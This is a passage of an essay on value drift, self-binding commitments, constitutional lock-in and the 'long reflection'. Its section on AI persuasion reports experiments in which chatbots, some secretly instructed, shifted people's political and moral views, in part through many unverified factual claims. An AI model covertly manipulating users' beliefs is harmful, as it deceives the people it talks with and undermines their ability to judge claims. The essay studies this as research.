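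Printing spread through much of Europe within fifty years of Gutenberg's first books, though most people could not read until much later. Reformers and their opponents both used it, so readers could often find a reply to what they had just read. By 1600 nobody could have got rid of the press, but people could still give up opinions they had taken from a book.

Mass schooling is more worrying than its familiarity suggests. Governments often meant it to form loyal citizens, and French teachers punished children for speaking Breton. Christiano thought it plausible that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and the decline of religion had together caused more unendorsed change in values than AI will. He saw no principled reason to expect those changes to be good and those from AI to be bad. His comparison is a useful check for anyone who thinks the older influences are harmless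 because they shaped her own values. Still, schoolchildren went home each evening to parents with older values, and different countries taught different things.

Drugs that alter motivation already exist. Some people who take dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively as a side effect. Relatives can usually see that something is wrong, and the gambling often stops when doctors reduce the dose. An implant that made everyone in a country a little more obedient would be harder to notice, because everyone's idea of normal would change too. Heritable genetic changes would be harder to reverse than a drug's effects, because they would not wear off.

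A contributor to LessWrong worries that, with such technologies, most people might approve of each step just before taking it, but the series might still end with values that nobody at the start would recognise as human. Ordinary history could also have this result, and devout people in 1400 might have said something similar about us. The technology makes such change faster, and perhaps reaches motives that upbringing and argument have never been able to change.

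### How far AI systems change people's views

The best evidence on AI persuasion is about political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main design, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the neutral chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

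The systems seem to have won because they could write much more. They sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When an AI system had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that the systems were using an old method of persuasion in much larger quantities, rather than a new one.

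The method protects people less than an exchange of reasons should. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people seemed largely unable to tell which claims were accurate.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI system persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision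 about donating.

Earlier experiments followed people for a shorter time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. In the follow-up, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The researchers also trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, and had it choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small AI system from about 6 points to 9. The researchers were already testing messages in a way no preacher could, and the methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

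*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of moral judgements, which are closer to ultimate values than opinions on policy are, but the study had only 53 participants, mostly in their early twenties. They rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 who returned. When it argued for stricter judgements, the average among the 26 people analysed rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later.

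The design makes these results hard to trust. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. People who give an unusually high or low rating often give a more moderate one the next time, whatever anyone says to them. The acts in the comparison condition had average ratings near the middle, so this tendency wouldn't have shown up there. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule it out, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have given much better evidence. Their evidence that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them is indirect, since it comes from participants rating the chatbot as no more convincing than a neutral one. The effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were inconsistent.

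At present, a single conversation with a persuasive AI system seems more like an evening with a tireless, somewhat unscrupulous debater than like an implant. Years of daily conversations with the same system could have a different effect, and so could a whole population's reliance on systems from a few companies. Repeated small effects might accumulate, or people might get used to them, and experiments with one or a few conversations can't show which would happen.

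### Whether caution would have blocked past progress

Every change was new once, so if novelty justifies caution, it seems to have justified caution about abolishing slavery. In 1780 a slave owner could have said that no great power had ever abolished slavery for good, that nobody knew what would follow, and that Parliament should wait.

One answer is to distinguish new values from new ways of changing values. The abolitionists reached an unusual conclusion, but they spread it with sermons, petitions and pamphlets, and their opponents could reply in the same way. Someone wary of new ways of changing minds has no reason to resist a new conclusion that people reach in familiar ways. That person also has no reason to resist most of the other changes that people now welcome, such as the acceptance of unmarried parents.

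Caution about new kinds of change would also have applied to printing and mass schooling, which were themselves new ways of changing minds. Many rulers did treat the press with caution, and required printers to get a licence. To explain why they were wrong, we also need to ask whether a new method leaves people able to notice what is happening to them, hear from those who disagree, and change back. Printing generally made these things easier. Schooling had mixed effects, since a government could control the lessons but couldn't always control what pupils read once they were literate. An implant that removed the wish to reconsider would make them harder.

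This distinction is useful, but it was easier to draw in hindsight. A magistrate in 1500 couldn't have known that printing would do more to expose errors than to spread them, and one of the early successes of the press was a manual for hunting witches. Our confidence that printing turned out well also comes from values that it helped to form. Ordinary life, too, sometimes removes the wish to go back. Few parents want to return to the outlook they had before their children were born, but they can usually still understand why someone would prefer not to have children, and they know people who have none.

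Caution also harms people, as the long delay between Britain's ban on the slave trade and its abolition of slavery harmed those who remained enslaved. Anyone who recommends waiting should therefore say what they expect to learn and who will suffer in the meantime. For the jealous man, waiting would do little harm, and a trial could teach him a lot. He could try a version of the implant that switches itself off after a month, while his wife keeps her jealousy and tells him what he has stopped caring about.

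## Fixing some values and leaving others open

The jealous man lets an implant change what he cares about, but he decides beforehand when it will stop. Most attempts to control later values are also partial. People bind themselves on a few matters, for a limited time, or until enough others agree to release them.

### Binding oneself

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes people who want to frustrate their own later wishes. Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, treats each of them as if made up of rival selves who take turns in command. He asks for a hotel room without a television, and would even pay extra for one, because he knows he will want to watch the late film. Someone who books a skiing holiday in July, by contrast, wants her winter preferences to prevail and is only guessing what they will be.

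Friends of a man who drinks too much may promise to take his car keys whatever he says later. Schelling thinks they usually feel bound to the sober man, who will ask them the next day what they did. Value drift differs because the earlier values may never return. If an altruist asks her friends to hold her to her pledge and then stops caring about charity at forty, she may never thank them for doing it.

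Schelling also admits that he isn't impartial. He writes only when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed doesn't get to argue its side. Similarly, most people who write about preventing value drift still have the values they want to protect.

American law, as Schelling describes it, doesn't let people make contracts with themselves. A guest at a weight-loss camp can leave whenever he asks, even if he signed up so that the staff would stop him. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law but also saw dangers in filling it. The wrong self might act first; for example, a drinker could legally oblige himself to keep whisky in the office. Someone who had agreed to a penalty for smoking might later learn that a harmless tobacco had come on the market. Other people might extort the promises. Schelling asks who would believe that couples renounced divorce freely if they could do so when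 applying for a marriage licence. He recommended cautious experiments and expected a sensible legal approach to take years or generations.

Altruists who worry about drift have given each other similar advice. One of them wanted to lock in his commitment to helping others and doing so effectively, but was much more cautious about binding himself to a specific cause or view of how much animals matter compared with people. A pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, without naming the recipients, fits this advice. Someone who makes the pledge can later drop a charity that does harm and support another, but she can't spend the money on herself without breaking her word.

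Another participant pointed out that justifying a binding commitment requires trust in one's present self as well as distrust of one's future self. Someone who thinks she hasn't yet worked out her ethics may reasonably wait to commit, even if there is a strong chance she will later lose interest in the question.

A critic of such pledges asked whether anyone would want, at twenty, to live by rules they had made at twelve. At forty, they may feel the same about the rules they made at twenty. One altruist replied that he expected to keep believing he should help others, but to feel increasingly drawn to spending money on himself and the people around him. A commitment would keep him doing what he had believed was right all along.

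His reply covers weakness of will but not a change of conviction. If he sincerely comes to believe that he owes strangers less, he still has no answer to the critic's question. But the question has more force against some rules than others. A twenty-year-old would resent a childhood vow never to kiss anyone, but might be content with a vow to be kind to her friends. This supports the advice to bind oneself only to broad commitments. However, broad commitments are also the easiest to reinterpret. A woman who promised simply to help others can decide that buying a new kitchen keeps her promise because it helps her family.

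In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) proposes a limit on self-binding that doesn't require judging which self has the better values. A person should preserve her health, an adequate education and income, the freedom to think critically, and whatever else her future self would need to live by any set of principles. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which their parents can violate by closing off important options too early. Viganò gives a similar right to an adult's future self, who, like a child, can't defend her interests against the person choosing for her. A young athlete may train for a professional career, for example, but she should also get an education that would let her do something else.

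By this standard, the altruist may pledge a tenth of her income but shouldn't give away the savings she would need to retrain at fifty. Feinberg himself didn't extend the right to adults, because he thought an adult's present autonomy takes precedence over his probable future good. Viganò answers that her version leaves the present self free to pursue its own principles. That is true of the athlete, who loses only some hours of training, but less so of a monk whose principles require a lifelong vow of poverty.

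### A limit set in advance

Self-binding is harder when values change a little at a time. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander replaces Gandhi's murder pill with a series of weaker ones. Each pill lowers Gandhi's reluctance to murder by 1 per cent and comes with $1 million. Gandhi could use the money to save lives, and a man with 99 per cent of his pacifism would hardly be dangerous. Suppose he decides to take five pills, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be sure he will still pursue his ideals.

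Suppose Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill lowers his reluctance to murder by one point from a starting level of 100. After five pills, he is slightly less pacifist when he decides about the sixth. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a successor whose reluctance is five points lower, the man at 95 will go down to 90, and the man at 90 to 85. After twenty such rounds he has $100 million and no objection to murder. The original Gandhi would have been horrified by this result, even though each version approved of the steps he took.

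Gandhi therefore has to set a limit before he takes the first pill and give himself a strong reason to keep it. He could swear an oath to stop at five. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a "Schelling fence", after Schelling's idea that an arbitrary point can matter if it stands out from the alternatives. Alexander uses midnight as a fence when he plays a computer game. At midnight, another ten minutes of play always seems worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and it will seem so again at 12:10, so he does better to treat midnight as the only limit he is likely to respect.

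A fence protects whatever values a person has when he builds it. A cruel man offered a series of kindness pills could use the same method to keep 95 per cent of his cruelty. Gandhi also knows exactly what each pill does, whereas an altruist whose values shift gradually as her friends change can't tell when she has reached 95 per cent. She could use something measurable instead, such as the share of her income she gives away. But that share may fall because her child is ill and not because she cares less, so the fence would sometimes restrict her when her values hadn't changed.

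### Deciding now or later

Fixing some values also has a drawback if the later self will know more. In the earlier example, the young woman thought the bird reserve and the music school equally likely to be the one worthwhile end, and value was the square root of the share that end received. An even split was worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so waiting was better only if a later self who put everything into one end had more than about a 71 per cent chance of choosing the right one.

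A more careful later self would hedge. If r is her chance of identifying the right end, she would give her favoured end the share x that maximises

r√x + (1 − r)√(1 − x).

The best share is r²/(r² + (1 − r)²), which gives an expected value of √(r² + (1 − r)²). At r = 0.7, she gives her favoured end about 84 per cent of the money, and the expected value is 0.76.

Now let c be the chance that something corrupts her values before she decides, so that she spends the money on nothing of worth. Leaving the decision to a later self who hedges is better than locking in the even split only if

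(1 − c)√(r² + (1 − r)²) > √0.5.

At r = 0.7, this requires a chance of corruption below about 7 per cent.

| Chance of identifying the right end | Value if she stakes everything | Value if she hedges | Highest acceptable chance of corruption if she hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 29% |

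Seven of the 16 people (44 per cent) in Savoie's more dedicated group cut back within five years. That is well above even the last figure in the table, though presumably few of them spent their money on completely worthless things.

The young woman can also decide part of the matter now and leave the rest open. Suppose she gives a quarter of the money to each end now and leaves the other half to her later self. With r at 0.7 and a 10 per cent chance of corruption, leaving everything open is worth 0.69, locking in everything is worth 0.71, and the mixed policy is worth 0.73. The mixed policy does better than leaving everything open because even a corrupted self can't take back the quarter that has already gone to the right end. In this model, she does better to leave at least some of the money open whenever (1 − c)r, the chance that the later self is both uncorrupted and right, is more than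 one half. At r = 0.7, this holds for a chance of corruption of up to about 29 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if she had to leave all of the money open or none of it.

These figures favor the present self because she estimates c, and she may exaggerate the risk by counting an honest change of mind as corruption. But a corrupted self might do harm with the money instead of just wasting it, which would make waiting less attractive.

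A further problem arises when the next person to receive the decision can also pass it on. A simple version of the economic model in which a series of agents decide or delegate shows the difficulty. Suppose each generation of delay adds 2.5 units of value through learning, while drift subtracts the square of the number of steps between a generation's values and those of whoever decides. A generation then gains 1.5 units if the next one decides (2.5 − 1) and 1 unit if the one after that decides (5 − 4), but loses 1.5 units if the decision waits for a third (7.5 − 9).

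Suppose there are seven generations, and the last must decide if nobody has done so before. The fifth and sixth will both leave the decision to the seventh. The fourth would have to wait three steps, which is too long, so it decides. The second and third will therefore leave the decision to the fourth. The first would also have to wait three steps, so it decides at once, although it would have preferred either of the next two generations to do so. In this version, every generation would be better off under a binding rule that made the second generation decide without dictating what it chose.

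In the full model, another possible remedy is for a government to pay early agents to be patient and tax later ones for the benefit. That is hard to arrange between generations, because the early ones would have to consume more and leave their successors the debt. In another version of the model, each generation's values vary randomly around the same average. A generation delegates only if its values are close enough to that average, so the generations with the most unusual values are the most likely to decide for everyone else.

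One reader of the model had treated drift as a small yearly chance of losing one's values altogether, which makes future resources worth less. He later thought that a small, certain drift every year might be a reason to spend much sooner, since each year a slightly different person decides whether to wait another year. Gandhi has the same problem in the thought experiment where each pill makes him slightly more willing to murder, and so more willing to take the next pill.

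### Constitutions

An entrenched constitutional clause is the closest most societies come to fully locking in a value. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. Few people now object to that, but the same device can protect any value. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have stopped any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. If ratified, it would have been an example of Schelling's wrong self acting first. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery by amendment instead.

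Even an entrenched clause depends on people willing to defend it. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1 per cent of the population, and a 49 per cent minority of atheists who hate religion. Members of one faith may be glad to see the government ban another. But after three bans, only 48 per cent of the population belongs to a permitted religion, and the atheists can ban the rest. A rule protecting every religion would prevent this, but only if believers defend it even for faiths they despise.

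Other constitutional rules allow change but slow it down. In Sweden, parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Schelling notes that legislatures guard against impulsive decisions with repeated readings and compulsory delays. He suggests that if people often made rash contracts, the law might require them to ratify each one three times.

Delay works well against short-lived enthusiasm. If a passing mood has a one-in-five chance of winning any given vote, and the votes are independent, it has only a 4 per cent chance of winning two. Delay does little against drift, because if a country's values have changed over thirty years, the new majority will still be there after the next election. Requiring a very large majority gives more protection, but it also protects bad provisions. Because an amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval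 of three-quarters of the states, 13 of the 50 can keep a rule that the rest have come to reject.

Sunset clauses put the burden on those who want to keep a rule, because it lapses unless they renew it. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson suggested in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He calculated that most adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then, and he thought the earth belonged to the living. Madison answered that the living benefit from what the dead have built, which may put them under an obligation, and that regular expiry would leave property and government insecure.

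The US Constitution of 1787 entrenched a protection for the slave trade but gave it an expiry date. Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and no earlier amendment could change this. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. The expiry date limited how long the clause could do harm, but even a temporary lock-in can be terrible for those who live under it. Traders brought tens of thousands of people into slavery before this one expired.

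### The long reflection

In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep humanity's options open. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision of the ideal future, because we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best achievable future would look like. He and the philosopher Toby Ord have instead promoted a "long reflection". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a stable state in which the world is safe from calamity and people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be.

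MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim he calls "viatopia". A society reaches viatopia when it is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do but knows that a good education will leave her many choices. Viganò gives her young athlete similar advice.

In his essay, MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. One is to design a utopia and aim for it, but he notes that earlier generations' utopias tend to look appalling to their descendants. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks this won't be enough if AI systems come to far exceed human ability, because people will then face many huge problems at once and need some way to choose between them. His provisional list of what viatopia requires includes material abundance,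 a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argues that power should also be widely distributed. He thinks a single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflection, and would be less likely to reflect well without equals who could disagree. He compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which he says locked in a process of deliberation that left room for experiments, instead of locking in a particular outcome. But people who design a process can write their own interests into it. The Convention also locked in an outcome for twenty years when it protected the slave trade, without consulting the people who would be enslaved.

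A long reflection could also go wrong from within. Armstrong warns that people's values may drift over that time, or reach agreement only by a random walk. The deferral model gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose each generation of reflection has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting the project. Even if the survivors eventually learned for certain which end was right, they would have to finish within 17 generations to do better than an even split today, because 0.98¹⁸ is less than 0.71.

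The calculation is unfavourable to the long reflection because it assumes that errors are never corrected. A society with many independent centres of debate might notice that one of them had gone wrong and correct it. The proposal also requires people to postpone only irreversible choices, so they can still cure diseases and free prisoners while the debate continues.

### Whether protecting openness is a lock-in

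A society can't stay open to every value, because people who hold certain values would have to close it to others. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. If those structures succeed, a zealot who wants one faith to rule for ever will have no real chance. This is a form of lock-in by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, because far fewer outcomes remain possible than before.

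The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related worry from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined a generation in which a few people, whom he called "the conditioners", could give their descendants whatever values they chose. They would dominate later people more completely than any earlier generation could. Carlsmith argues that an inclusive, democratic process wouldn't remove this inequality, because even everyone alive would be a tiny number compared with all the people whose values their decision shaped.

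This is a serious objection to a long reflection that ends with a permanent verdict, but a weaker one to protecting openness, because later people can use the freedom it gives them to reject most of what the founders believed. People in an open society can also vote to close it, if the law allows, but they can't vote to reopen it once it is perfectly closed. Someone who is unsure which kind of lock-in is better therefore has a reason to start with openness.

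Lewis contrasted two ways of shaping the young. Old birds teach young birds to fly, as they do themselves, while a poultry-keeper shapes birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. People who protect openness are more like the old birds as long as they keep their own convictions open to revision, but they become more like the poultry-keeper if they exempt the convictions they like best.

Lewis wouldn't have been satisfied with this, because he thought only an objective moral standard, binding on teachers and pupils alike, could keep such influence from being tyranny. Carlsmith guesses that Lewis would regard even well-behaved conditioners as tyrants if they saw their standards as merely their own preferences. Anti-realists can't offer him an objective standard, but they can offer a rule that binds them as well as their descendants, which is much better than what the conditioners intended.

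One of Forethought's readers suggested that society should perhaps remain provisional "all the way down" and never give a final answer to how to live. No generation would then have the last word, even if people finally agreed after ten thousand years of debate. Those people could still live by their answer and teach it to their children, and would lack only the power to impose it on descendants who came to disagree.

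### Change within bounds

Armstrong considers a more controlled kind of openness. His research agenda would combine a person's present preferences into one stable set. He expects human preferences to become stable before long anyway, which is a problem for people who see moral growth as part of who they are.

Some of what looks like moral growth can continue without any change in ultimate values. A person who wants humanity to flourish might become an anarchist after learning that anarchism would achieve this. A group can also make something like moral progress if its decisions give everyone's existing preferences roughly equal weight. Armstrong also considers a slider that would gradually make people less selfish, but he thinks this feels like a cheat, because we would already know what we were going to become and would only be getting there more slowly.

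Armstrong's remaining suggestion is to let values change within certain areas. Someone would have to define these areas carefully to prevent random change, but he thinks the main difficulty is efficiency. People whose aims will change can't pursue any of them as well as people whose aims stay fixed. For example, a family that plants oaks for its grandchildren has partly wasted its work if the grandchildren prefer open meadows. He therefore thinks there would have to be strong pressure to preserve actual change, or people might keep a right to change that they never used. He suggests we accept the lost efficiency for the sake of a process we value, much as a climber walks up a mountain that has a cable car.

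Armstrong doesn't say where the bounds should go. People would probably leave open what they regard as matters of taste and fix whatever they feel most strongly about. English churchmen in 1400 might have let fashions in dress and music change, but fixed the ban on charging interest and the disgrace of birth outside marriage, both of which their descendants were glad to lose.

An alternative is to fix the conditions under which people can notice a mistake and correct it, such as the freedom to criticise and a hearing for the people a practice harms. These conditions would have let the churchmen's descendants change their minds about interest and marriage. But they aren't neutral either. The churchmen would have rejected them because they believed a heretic could lead his listeners to damnation, so they saw the freedom to criticise doctrine as a danger to other people.
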